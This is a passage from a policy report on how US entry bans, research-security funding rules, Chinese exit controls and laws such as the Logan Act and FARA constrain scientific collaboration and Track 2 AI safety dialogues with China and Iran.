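Iranian scientists have no such protection. Iran was among the 12 countries in the ban of June 2025, so the United States had barred most new Iranian visitors more than 14 months before OFAC suspended the academic licenses. The ban preceded both the twelve-day war and the larger war of 2026. It was part of a general policy on immigration and terrorism and was not aimed at scientists, but scientists in Iran still lost access to American conferences.

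A second proclamation, *Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals* (Federal Register, 2025), extended the restrictions to 39 countries from January 1, 2026. It suspends all entry from 19 of them, with some exceptions. For 19 others, it suspends immigrant visas and the visitor, student and exchange visas that scientists normally use. Turkmenistan, the remaining country, regained those temporary visas because its government had improved how it checks identities and shares information. Other governments could follow this example to get a restriction lifted, but their scientists can't make those improvements themselves.

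The ban does not apply to people who already had a valid visa when it took effect, or to dual nationals travelling on the passport of an unrestricted country. It also exempts permanent residents, holders of diplomatic and certain other official visas, and athletes coming for the World Cup, the Olympics or another major event. It has no exception for scientists or students, so an invitation to lecture does not exempt an Iranian mathematician.

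Under the entry ban, an Iranian official may still come to the United Nations on a diplomatic visa, while a professor has to seek a waiver. OFAC's publishing license instead favors Iranian professors over people writing for their government.

Most scientists can enter only with a waiver, which the secretary of state may grant case by case to someone whose travel would serve a "national interest". The number of scientists who have received one doesn't seem to be public. Because waivers are discretionary, conference organizers can't plan around them, but a government that wanted a particular AI safety meeting to happen could grant them quickly.

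When Trump restricted travel from Iran in September 2017, he exempted holders of student and exchange visas, subject to extra screening. The exchange category includes visiting researchers, so this came close to an exemption for academic contact. The June 2025 ban dropped it, and any president can do the same to an exemption that exists only in a proclamation.

In August 2026 a federal judge struck down a separate pause on immigrant visas for 75 countries. The judge found that it discriminated by nationality and exceeded the secretary of state's authority, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. But the law against such discrimination covers immigrant visas, and a scientist coming for a conference or a year of research needs a temporary one. The 39-country ban remained in effect, and Fonseca (2026), in *US Visa Curbs on Cubans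 Remain in Force*, confirmed in November that Cubans still could not get tourist or student visas.

The main American entry rules for scientists in December 2026 are these:

| Rule | Whom it affects | Room for scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 39-country entry ban | All Iranians without an exception; visitors, students and exchange scholars from most of the other countries | Case-by-case waiver |
| Proclamation 10043 | Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to military-civil fusion | Undergraduates and irrelevant fields exempt; waivers possible |
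| Technology review | Applicants in sensitive fields, from any country | Clearance after individual review |

China and Russia are not among the 39 countries, so a Chinese AI researcher with no disqualifying affiliation can still apply for a visa to attend a meeting in California. However, NASA has barred Chinese nationals from its facilities since September 2025, even those with valid visas.

### The security case

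Governments have a good reason to screen researchers at the border. Export controls do little to stop long-term visitors from picking up know-how, which worried the Corson panel. In 2020 the White House said China was using graduate students to steal American technology. A State Department spokesperson gave much the same reason for the 2025 measures, according to The Conference Board's *US Department of Education Increases Scrutiny of International Student Visas*.

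Some students have worked for Chinese intelligence. Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago in 2013 to study electrical engineering and collected background reports on engineers and scientists whom Chinese officers might recruit. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he received an eight-year sentence. His spying did not depend on access to a university laboratory, so the case only partly supports a rule aimed at research.

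In 2020 prosecutors also charged several visiting Chinese researchers with hiding military ties on their visa applications, but they dropped five of these cases in July 2021. Hiding a military post from a consular officer is a good reason to refuse a visa, whether or not the person stole anything. But these cases are a better argument for asking applicants hard questions than for excluding everyone who attended a certain university.

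Screening by institution lets officials process thousands of applications quickly, but it misses a spy with an ordinary degree and excludes a civil engineer from Harbin who has never worked for the military. Individual review is slower and needs trained staff, as Visas Mantis showed, but it can help officials tell the spy from the engineer.

### Where excluded researchers go

The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 370,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education's annual counts. Proclamation 10043 explains little of this drop, because it exempts undergraduates, whose numbers fell much faster than those of graduate students. The pandemic, costs and better universities in China are more likely causes.

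The economists Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues isolated the effect of political tension more carefully in a 2024 working paper. They used scientists' CVs to compare how the choices of ethnically Chinese graduate students changed with how other students' choices changed. Between 2016 and 2019, the Chinese group became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral program and more likely to go to other English-speaking countries. This result reflects the general worsening of relations, including any fear of visa trouble, and the study period ends before the proclamation. Still, the result suggests that restrictions move many researchers elsewhere instead of ending their careers.

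The evidence on Iranians is mostly testimony. In April 2026 Goodarzi collected accounts from 44 people affected by American immigration restrictions, over three-quarters of them already in the United States. Six in ten said their immigration cases were frozen or delayed, two-thirds said they risked losing a job or an offer, and about half said they had missed an academic term or training milestone. One respondent, who designed cancer treatments with AI in San Francisco, lost her job because officials had not decided on her work permit. People in trouble are the most likely to answer such a call, so these shares can't be generalized to all Iranian scientists. The accounts do show that a measure against new arrivals can spread to people already admitted, since most of the cases began with a processing freeze in December 2025. In June 2026 a judge ruled against policies aimed at immigrants from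 the 39 countries (The National, *US judge rejects Trump policies aimed at immigrants from 39 countries*, 2026).

Lost conference visits are harder to count because a cancelled talk doesn't produce a paper. Moving a meeting abroad doesn't always prevent visa problems, as Germany's refusals before IJCAI 2026 showed.

### China's exit controls

A Chinese researcher who gets an American visa may still need permission to leave China. Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, executives of state companies and some university researchers. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval for foreign trips. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent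 at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026).

By late September, the authorities were reportedly also requiring the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval even for short holidays. According to Bloomberg's account, as summarized in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), officials expected to add more names but had not imposed a total ban. The official aim was to keep critical technology from leaking abroad. Outside observers suspected that the authorities also wanted to stop whole families from emigrating.

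These approvals are separate from a regulation that took effect on September 15, 2026. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central authorities bar Chinese citizens from leaving China if they have broken rules on technology exports in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The text, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), sets no maximum term for this kind of ban and makes no exception for science. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. They could probably invoke the national security exception in a case about sensitive AI technology.

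Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that the regulation creates no general system of exit permits. It applies only when there has been a violation, so officials may not use it against people merely because they work on AI. On this reading, the approvals that Bloomberg described must rest on some other authority, and a DeepSeek engineer who has broken no rule may still need approval. An informal requirement is harder to challenge than a published one, because there may be no written decision to appeal.

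The regulation may also discourage conversation abroad. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether even conversations could count as transferring controlled technology, and they list AI among the fields that need particular care. An engineer invited to a safety workshop in Singapore would have to decide beforehand how much to say about a model's weaknesses. American conference organizers faced nearly the same question in 1980, when the Commerce Department treated talks as exports.

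It is unclear how strictly Beijing will apply the rules. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that outsiders would know only after the first cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong also pointed to Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in June 2026. China says he is suspected of breaking its laws, while the US government says China held him improperly. His case may worry American researchers considering a visit to a Chinese laboratory more than visa requirements do.

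Holding AI safety meetings in a third country removes the need for an American visa but not for Chinese approval. Meeting online removes both requirements, but participants lose the trust and know-how that people gain by working in the same room. If Beijing decides which of its experts may travel, those who come will tend to be people it trusts, as Soviet exchange visitors were. This makes frank discussion among scientists harder, but it can help when the purpose is to get a warning to someone in government.

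## US research-security rules and the decline in collaboration with China

The fundamental research exclusion lets an American biologist and a coauthor in Shanghai share unpublished results without an export license. But if the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, pays for the work, they also have to meet its grant conditions. Since 2018, federal agencies and Congress have added many such conditions while the export exclusion has stayed the same, and American and Chinese researchers now write fewer papers together.

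### Investigations and prosecutions

On August 20, 2018, Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, asked American universities to look for foreign funding that their scientists had not disclosed. Grant applicants already had to list their other sources of support, but universities had rarely checked. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that known inquiries had reached 214 scientists at 93 institutions by July 2021, and that 90% of the cases involved money or activities in China. Although the NIH could not fire professors, it could withhold grants from their universities. Science magazine reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists the agency had asked about had lost their jobs.

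In the fall of 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Most of these cases concerned information the scientists had left off official forms, not theft. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment program and hiding income from a university in Wuhan. A month later prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, after learning that he had not been required to disclose the ties they had accused him of hiding.

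*The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) describes very little evidence that the program had uncovered any premature transfer of trade secrets to China. The Justice Department closed the program on February 23, 2022, but said it would keep pursuing threats from foreign governments. *Pandora's Box* reports that Monica Bertagnolli, a later NIH director, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

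### Disclosure and talent programs

On January 14, 2021, in its last week, the first Trump administration issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), directing agencies to strengthen their protections against foreign interference in research. Applicants for research funding from any federal agency must disclose foreign positions, funding and in-kind support. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run a security program that covers training, cybersecurity and foreign travel.

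The Biden administration kept the memorandum and wrote the detailed guidance. *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), a chronology by the Association of American Universities (AAU), shows that the agencies finished a common disclosure form only in December 2023. In February 2026, universities were still waiting for the final guidelines on travel and cybersecurity.

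The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 went further than NSPM-33, which does not forbid researchers to take Chinese grants. The act bars anyone in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from federal research awards. The term covers programs run by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that reward researchers for acts such as handing over intellectual property, recruiting colleagues or keeping the contract secret. Applicants must certify that they are not in such a program. The act also requires universities that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds to report gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from countries of concern, as NSF's *Important Notice* explains.

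The same act exempts ordinary science from the talent-program ban. Agencies may not use the ban to stop researchers from publishing, speaking at conferences or advising foreign students. The exemption does not apply if an institution on a certain Pentagon list funds or organizes the activity.

### Lists that cut off research money

The Pentagon's list of foreign institutions of concern comes from Section 1286 of the defense act for fiscal 2019, which also required the Pentagon to work with universities on protecting defense research. The Pentagon published the first version in 2023, together with a policy of checking for security risks in the fundamental research it funds. At first, a partner on the list counted as one risk among several. In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research done with listed institutions. The next year's act extended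 the ban, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*.

NSF, which supplies about a quarter of federal funding for basic research at universities, also tightened its research-security rules. In June 2024 it introduced a process for weighing the security risks of individual proposals. In its July 2026 letter, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, NSF abandoned this approach for institutions on government lists because it had decided that no safeguards would be enough. The letter barred senior researchers on an NSF grant from working on the funded project with a listed institution or any of its employees, and from holding a position there or accepting its research support while the grant lasted.

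The NSF ban would draw on 12 lists, by Ohio State University's count. They name hundreds of leading Chinese universities and laboratories, according to a Science article excerpted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. A Senate bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would write a similar ban into law for all federally funded research, so no agency could lift it alone.

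A draft rule proposed by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in May 2026 is broader still. It would forbid the use of any federal grant for "collaboration with, or activities in, a covered foreign country", as quoted by Granted AI. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, recently moved from Berkeley to Tsinghua University, according to 华侨网's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规，“几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026). Tsinghua is not on NSF's lists, so an American with an NSF grant could still work with Yaghi under NSF's policy but not under OMB's.

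OMB received nearly half a million comments on the proposed rule. The Washington Post analyzed 50,000 of them and found about 88% negative, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). Congress then barred OMB from finishing the rule before December 11, 2026, in a spending law that passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 (Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026)). These margins don't show that Congress wanted to protect work with China, because the law also kept the government open and the rule would also let political appointees override scientific reviewers. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* warns that OMB can issue the rule after that date unless Congress renews the block.

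NSF had planned to start its own ban on October 1, according to the University of Rochester. After receiving more than 3,000 comments on its new grant rules, the agency published a revised draft on October 28 that no longer followed OMB's unfinished rule (FASEB, 2026). In early December, the limits on foreign partners were still a proposal, and universities were still asking for changes (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*).

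| Funder | Restriction on work with China | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | No money for fundamental research with institutions on the Section 1286 list | In force |
| NASA | No money for bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies | In force since 2011 |
| NIH | Prior approval for significant work done abroad | In force; scope disputed |
| NSF | No funded work with institutions on 12 lists, or with their employees | Proposed |
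| All agencies (OMB rule) | No grant money for collaboration with covered countries | Proposed; blocked until December 11 |

It isn't clear whether writing a paper together always counts as collaboration. The NIH has long required approval when scientists do a significant part of a funded project abroad. *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the NIH began in 2026 to flag papers merely because an author had a foreign affiliation, even if that author had done the work while visiting the United States. One NIH institute reportedly wanted universities to promise that Americans who had written flagged papers would not work with their foreign-affiliated coauthors again.

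Certification makes this uncertainty financially risky. Under the False Claims Act, an institution that knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and employees who report it can receive a share of the money recovered. For this reason, the law firm Steptoe advises everyone with NSF funding to review their partnerships and outside positions.

Some universities have ended partnerships in China though no law required it. Georgia Tech announced in September 2024 that it would leave its joint institute in Shenzhen, and the University of Michigan ended its institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University in January 2025. Both acted after pressure from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

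### NASA and the Wolf Amendment

The NASA restriction is named after Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia. It is part of an annual spending act and would lapse if Congress left it out, but Congress has always renewed it. NASA may make an exception if it consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that the work poses no risk of leaking sensitive technology. In 2023 NASA used this procedure to let researchers it funds apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back.

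NASA has at times gone further than the amendment requires. In 2013 its Ames center rejected Chinese applicants for a conference on planets around other stars, and several prominent American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf wrote to NASA that it had misread the law, which mainly concerned bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and did not cover individuals who weren't representing that government. NASA reversed the decision before the conference.

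In September 2025, NASA barred Chinese nationals from its facilities, computer networks and online meetings. It described this as an internal security measure and did not reverse it this time. By June 2026, NASA had reportedly told some grant holders that papers written with researchers in China might violate the Wolf Amendment, and that the grant holders could be sued under the False Claims Act. NASA denied that its interpretation had changed. Rock-Torcivia reports that Northwestern University nevertheless advised its NASA-funded researchers to exclude anyone with connections to a Chinese institution, regardless of nationality.

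In one case involving the amendment, prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a part-time post in Beijing so that he could work on NASA projects. The jury deadlocked, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA.

The amendment also applies to the White House science office. Its director, John Holdren, met Chinese officials anyway in May 2011. Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. The Justice Department said Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. No court has settled the question, and it could come up again if Congress barred officials from spending money on AI safety talks with Beijing.

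### The US–China science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, the first agreement between the two countries after they normalized relations (Lim, 2024). Government agencies arranged joint projects under it. In the 1990s, for example, American and Chinese health researchers followed about 250,000 women in China and found that folic acid pills greatly reduced the risk of serious defects of the brain and spine in their babies.

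The United States and China usually renewed their science and technology agreement for five years at a time. From 2023, with critics in Congress calling for its end, the Biden administration agreed only to six-month extensions, and the agreement lapsed in August 2024. On December 13, 2024, the two governments renewed it for five years, backdated to the lapse, but limited it to basic research. The new version excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI and semiconductors, and it adds terms on researcher safety and data sharing.

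University scientists never needed this agreement to write papers together, so the lapse did not stop them. Government scientists who exchange data on influenza or earthquakes depend on it more. Neither government seems to have announced a major new project under it since the renewal. The agreement probably offers nothing to AI safety research, because it excludes work based on the technology involved, whatever the purpose.

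### How far joint papers have fallen

Researchers in the United States and China still collaborate with each other more than those in any other two countries, but their joint work has declined. In biomedicine, the share of American papers with Chinese co-authors had been growing, but growth slowed in 2019 and the share then fell. An analysis in Nature found that the number of joint papers across all fields fell for the first time in 2021.

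*正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, cites a longer count that shows a 20% drop between 2017 and 2024. The count comes from a November 2025 report by the Quincy Institute, a Washington research group that favors a restrained foreign policy. The commentary also argues that the lists NSF wants to use were never meant to stop research collaboration, which is true of the Entity List.

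Collaboration with China has held up better in AI than in research overall. Stanford's AI Index found that the number of joint US-China AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though it grew by only about 2% in 2021. Wired counted 134 NeurIPS papers with authors in both countries in 2024 and 141 in 2025, about 3% of the total each year. One reason may be that companies fund much AI research, so federal grant conditions affect less of it.

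*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. But most American papers in that field have no foreign author. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their figures end before the strictest funding bans.

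### Effects on individual scientists

Jia and colleagues tested whether the NIH inquiries had hurt American research. They identified 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and a comparison group of 78,086 who had published with researchers in other foreign countries in those years but with nobody in China up to 2018. They compared how the two groups' work changed from 2015–2018 to 2019–2021.

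The scientists with Chinese partners published about 2% fewer papers indexed in PubMed, a biomedical database, than the comparison group, and those papers received about 10% fewer citations. Twelve scientists whom the researchers interviewed gave reasons that fit this result: lost NIH funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and reluctance to begin new projects there.

Before 2019, the scientists with Chinese partners already published about twice as many papers a year as the other group. When Jia and colleagues adjusted for earlier productivity and Asian ancestry, the estimated loss of citations to PubMed papers fell by about half, to the 10% they report. Other differences that they couldn't measure may therefore also affect the estimate.

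Lower citation counts also don't necessarily mean worse research. A 2024 working paper by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found that scientists in China sharply reduced their citations of American work, while Americans cited Chinese work as much as before. Americans with Chinese partners probably had more readers in China to lose, so part of the 10% drop may reflect a smaller audience. The same paper estimated that rising anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%. It found no productivity loss for the average researcher in China from citing less American work.

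Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, mostly in the last months of the China Initiative, and published the results in 2023. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. According to Rock-Torcivia, 65% also worried about collaborating with China, and 86% found it harder to recruit international students than five years earlier. ABC 17 News reported that some had considered giving up federal grants, which would free them from the new conditions.

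The survey can't show how common this fear was among all scientists of Chinese descent, because worried people had more reason to answer it. It also had no comparison group or earlier round, so it can't show how much the prosecutions changed people's feelings.

### Other explanations for the decline

The pandemic is the most obvious alternative explanation. China largely closed its borders from March 2020 until January 2023, which ended most visits. Jia and colleagues point out that the gap they found opened in 2019, before the virus spread. For citations, this timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a paper published in 2019 collects most of its citations in later years.

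Their comparison of fields is more convincing. Losses were larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and had worked more with China, and the pandemic is unlikely to have affected those fields more than others. If the Quincy Institute's count is right, the number of joint papers was also still well below its 2017 level in 2024, a year after China reopened.

China's own policies are harder to rule out as a cause of the decline. In February 2020, its education and science ministries told universities to stop rewarding scientists for the sheer number of papers they published in international journals and to give more weight to work in Chinese ones. Laws passed in 2021 restricted sending data abroad. Both changes would discourage joint papers. Jia and colleagues' main comparison can't separate their effects from those of American measures, because both countries' policies mainly affected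 scientists with Chinese partners. A better test would compare China's joint papers with American scientists to its joint papers with, say, German scientists, since Chinese rules should have reduced both.

Chinese laboratories may also need American partners less than they used to. A study quoted in *‘All things are in flux’* found that China was already a major source of funding and intellectual leadership in joint research.

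The drop in Chinese students accounts for some of the lost joint papers, since doctoral students often connect an American laboratory with their former one in China. But most of the drop was among undergraduates, who write few papers. Visa refusals and the fear of them also kept some graduate students away, so the drop in students is partly another effect of American policy.

Some of the decline may reflect changes in the affiliations researchers list rather than in who works together. The Nature analysis found that the number of researchers listing affiliations in both the US and China fell by more than 20% between 2018 and 2021. When a professor gives up a part-time post in Beijing, or stops listing it, a paper can stop counting as a US-China collaboration even though the same people did the work.

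American measures very probably caused part of the decline, especially in biomedicine, but nobody has measured how much. The 10% figure describes citations to individual scientists' work, not the number of joint papers, so it can't be used to estimate this.

### The case for the rules

Some researchers did steal, and many more hid foreign ties. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple who ran laboratories at a children's hospital in Ohio, pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiring to steal its trade secrets and sell them through a company in China. In the NIH inquiries, Science reported, universities found some evidence for the agency's suspicions in all but 14 of 246 cases. An agency that doesn't know about a scientist's second laboratory abroad can't tell whether it is funding research that someone else already funds, or who else will own the results. The FBI says that China encourages recruits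 to its talent programs to stay in their American jobs so that they keep their access to unpublished data.

Open collaboration can also involve military institutes. In February 2026 two congressional committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who also held a post at a research center of the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. About 58 of the professor's papers acknowledged US Energy Department support, and 31 of those had co-authors at the center, according to Mayer Brown. Taxpayers can reasonably object to supporting that partnership, even though the papers were public and nobody has shown that they helped China build a weapon. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls a ban on funding such work "straightforward" (Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects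 with flagged Chinese institutions*).

The argument is weaker for a ban that covers every employee of a large university. Like the 2020 visa proclamation, NSF's policy would restrict people based on their institution, and American researchers would have no way to show that a particular project is harmless. The ban also would not have stopped the thefts in Ohio, which were already crimes and did not depend on a listed partner. Disclosure rules, by contrast, could have revealed the Stanford professor's second post and let the Energy Department decide whether to continue its funding.

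## The Logan Act and the legal exposure of private dialogues with foreign officials

Most private policy dialogues run without federal grants, so the funding rules that discourage joint papers with China largely don't apply to them. Americans who take part in Track 2 dialogues are instead subject to laws about whom they talk to and on whose behalf. The Logan Act is the best known of these laws and the least likely to result in a prison sentence.

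### A private mission to France

In 1798 the United States was fighting an undeclared naval war with France. George Logan, a Pennsylvania doctor, sailed there on his own initiative with a letter of introduction from Vice President Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition to President John Adams. The French government received him warmly, and he came home announcing that France wanted a settlement. France did want to avoid a wider war, but Adams's supporters thought Logan had invited it to choose which American party to negotiate with, and in January 1799 Congress made such missions a crime.

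The fullest official reading of the act is the Department of Justice's *The Logan Act* (2020), an opinion written for the attorney general. Under it, prosecutors must prove four things:

- **Citizenship.** The accused is an American citizen, in any country. A Chinese colleague can't break the act directly but could be guilty of helping an American do so.
- **No authority.** The executive branch had not given permission. Permission needs no set form, and officials have sometimes implied it by approving a passport for a stated purpose.
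- **Contact with a foreign government.** The citizen communicated with a foreign government, or with one of its officers or agents. A newspaper article for the general public doesn't count, but a private letter can count even if nobody answers it.
- **Intent.** The citizen meant to influence the foreign government in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat American "measures". The dispute or measure has to be specific.

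The act exempts people who ask a foreign government to make good an injury it caused them.

### Two indictments and no conviction

In 1803 a grand jury indicted Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer, under the Logan Act for writing a newspaper article that favored a separate western nation allied with France. He apparently fled, and the case went no further. The Justice Department now thinks the article did not violate the act, because Flournoy was addressing the public.

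Jonas Levy's case fits the act much better. Levy wrote to Mexico's president, urging him to reject a treaty with the United States over a railway route for which Levy held a rival permit. Prosecutors charged him in 1852 but dropped the case after the Mexican president refused to hand over the letter. The Congressional Research Service found no indictment under the act since then.

Critics say the act is too vague to enforce. In 1964 a federal judge in New York, hearing a business dispute about Iranian oil, doubted the act's constitutionality because its terms "defeat" and "measures" had no clear meaning. The judge did not decide the question but urged Congress to fix the wording, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act*. A Justice Department task force called the act "quite possibly unconstitutional" in 1978, though it had not studied the point closely.

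The department replied in 2020 that both words appear in other criminal laws, and that the intent requirement protects people who break the rule by accident. This is only partly convincing, because someone who knows what they intend may still be unable to tell whether an idea American negotiators floated last month is a "measure of the United States".

The argument that the act has lapsed through disuse is weaker. The Supreme Court said in 1953 that failing to enforce a law does not repeal it, and Congress amended the Logan Act in 1994 to remove the cap on fines. A free-speech defense might be stronger, because the department considered only whether the act is invalid in every case and left open what a particular defendant might argue.

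Some evidence suggests that the act deters conduct it does not prohibit. In 1950 an American airline cited it as a reason not to appear before a Canadian regulator, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson explained that it did not apply. But the act has not stopped private talks on AI. Brookings' *From Geneva* features R. David Edelman, who has taken part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years.

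### Three meetings

Suppose American AI experts meet professors from Tsinghua University in Singapore to compare ways of testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Tsinghua is a public university, so a prosecutor might argue that its professors are agents of the Chinese government. The case would still fail, because nobody at the meeting is trying to change Beijing's conduct in a dispute. Export controls on what the Americans disclose are a more realistic worry.

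Now suppose Washington has proposed that the two countries notify each other of serious AI accidents, and the same experts tell a Chinese official that the terms are lopsided and Beijing should reject them. If no one in the executive branch approved the conversation, it appears to meet all four requirements. Hoping for a better agreement would not help the experts.

Urging the official to accept the proposal might be illegal too. The Justice Department reads the act as covering interference in a specific negotiation "whether to help or to hinder". Taken literally, this would criminalize much of what Track 2 dialogues are meant to do. An expert who only explains the American position, or reports Chinese objections back home, faces less legal risk. Even in the clearest case, prosecutors would have to prove what people said in private, and a trial would risk the ruling on the act's constitutionality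 that the government has avoided for two centuries. Participants are far more likely to receive an angry letter from a congressional committee than to be indicted.

If the experts met while American and Chinese forces were fighting, the elements of a Logan Act violation would stay the same, but many more subjects would become disputes between the two governments. Advice on testing AI systems could then look like an attempt to influence how China's military uses them, and practical help to an enemy's forces could amount to treason.

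The government would also have quicker options than a trial, such as refusing passports. In 1917, weeks after the United States entered the First World War, the State Department refused them to Americans who wanted to attend a socialist peace conference in Stockholm, and warned that attending would violate the Logan Act. It said it would not use the act against unofficial meetings about peace "in the abstract". It objected to the Stockholm conference because hostile governments had given some delegates at least a "quasi-official status", a description that also fits many Track 2 participants. The Pugwash meetings continued through the worst of the Cold War, but they were never tested by open fighting between the two superpowers.

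### Working for a foreign government

Other laws carry longer sentences than the Logan Act, and prosecutors have used them.

| Law | What could trigger it in a dialogue | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Act | Urging a foreign official to act in a dispute with the United States | 3 years |
| Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) | Unregistered political work in the United States at a foreign party's request | 5 years |
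| Section 951 of the criminal code | Acting in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general | 10 years |
| Sanctions under IEEPA | Willfully providing a service to a blocked person | 20 years |
| Material-support ban | Knowingly training or advising a designated terrorist organization | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), passed in 1938, is mainly a disclosure law. An American who returns from Beijing convinced that the two countries should share test results doesn't have to register before telling senators so. If the Chinese hosts asked the American to see those senators, registration may be necessary. FARA exempts purely academic and scientific work, but the exemption ends when the work becomes political activity for a foreign party. This limit is hard to apply to dialogues, because participants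 are supposed to take the other side's ideas home.

In July 2024 prosecutors charged Sue Mi Terry, a think-tank scholar and former CIA analyst, with secretly working for South Korea in return for expensive gifts. South Korea's status as a U.S. ally did not prevent the charges. The government has since dropped the case, according to Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi had told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA and Section 951 only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. That makes a case against a dialogue participant unlikely for now, but another attorney general could quickly withdraw the instruction.

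### Talking to people under sanctions

A dialogue about military AI may need to include people whom the United States has sanctioned. For example, Li Shangfu was on the SDN list throughout his time as China's defense minister in 2023. IEEPA's exemption for personal communication lets Americans talk with such people, but organizers have had more trouble finding out whether they may invite them.

The dispute over the Beirut Exchange is the closest case to a Track 2 meeting, because it concerned small-group political discussions. The organizer applied to OFAC in April 2022 for a meeting that summer, and OFAC refused. OFAC withdrew its refusal only after a lawsuit, described in the Knight Institute's *The Foundation for Global Political Exchange v. Department of the Treasury*. The withdrawal letter, *Case No. MUL-2022-904838-1*, is dated November 8, 2024, more than two years after the application.

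OFAC has since applied the same approach to a scholarly society. The Middle East Studies Association wanted to host an online event with Francesca Albanese, a United Nations human rights expert whom the United States had sanctioned. In December 2025, two months after the society's lawyers asked, the Treasury replied that the event could go ahead, according to the Knight Institute's *The ICC Sanctions and the Exchange of Ideas Across Borders*.

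However, when the foreign policy expert Josh Paul asked in 2026 about testifying in a Canadian court for a sanctioned Palestinian group, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, gave him a license with conditions and a time limit. OFAC seems less strict about Americans listening to a sanctioned person than about Americans offering that person their expertise. An AI safety dialogue would often involve both, and paying a sanctioned guest's airfare or fee would be riskier than either.

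### Material support and *Holder*

The harshest rule applies to groups the secretary of state has designated as foreign terrorist organizations. Federal law forbids giving them "material support", which includes training, services and expert advice.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the plaintiffs were Americans who wanted to teach a Kurdish group and a Sri Lankan group how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and petition the United Nations. Both groups were on the US list of foreign terrorist organizations. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government could punish this teaching, accepting that even benign help can lend a violent group legitimacy and strain relations with allies. The plaintiffs could still speak freely about the groups and advocate for them independently, but they could not coordinate their help with the groups.

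By this reasoning, good intentions and a peaceful subject don't protect an AI safety dialogue. A dialogue with China is protected because no part of the Chinese government is on the terrorist list. But the United States added Iran's Revolutionary Guards in 2019, the first time it had listed part of a foreign government. An American who trained Guards officers to keep an AI system from firing by mistake could go to prison.

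### The International Criminal Court rulings

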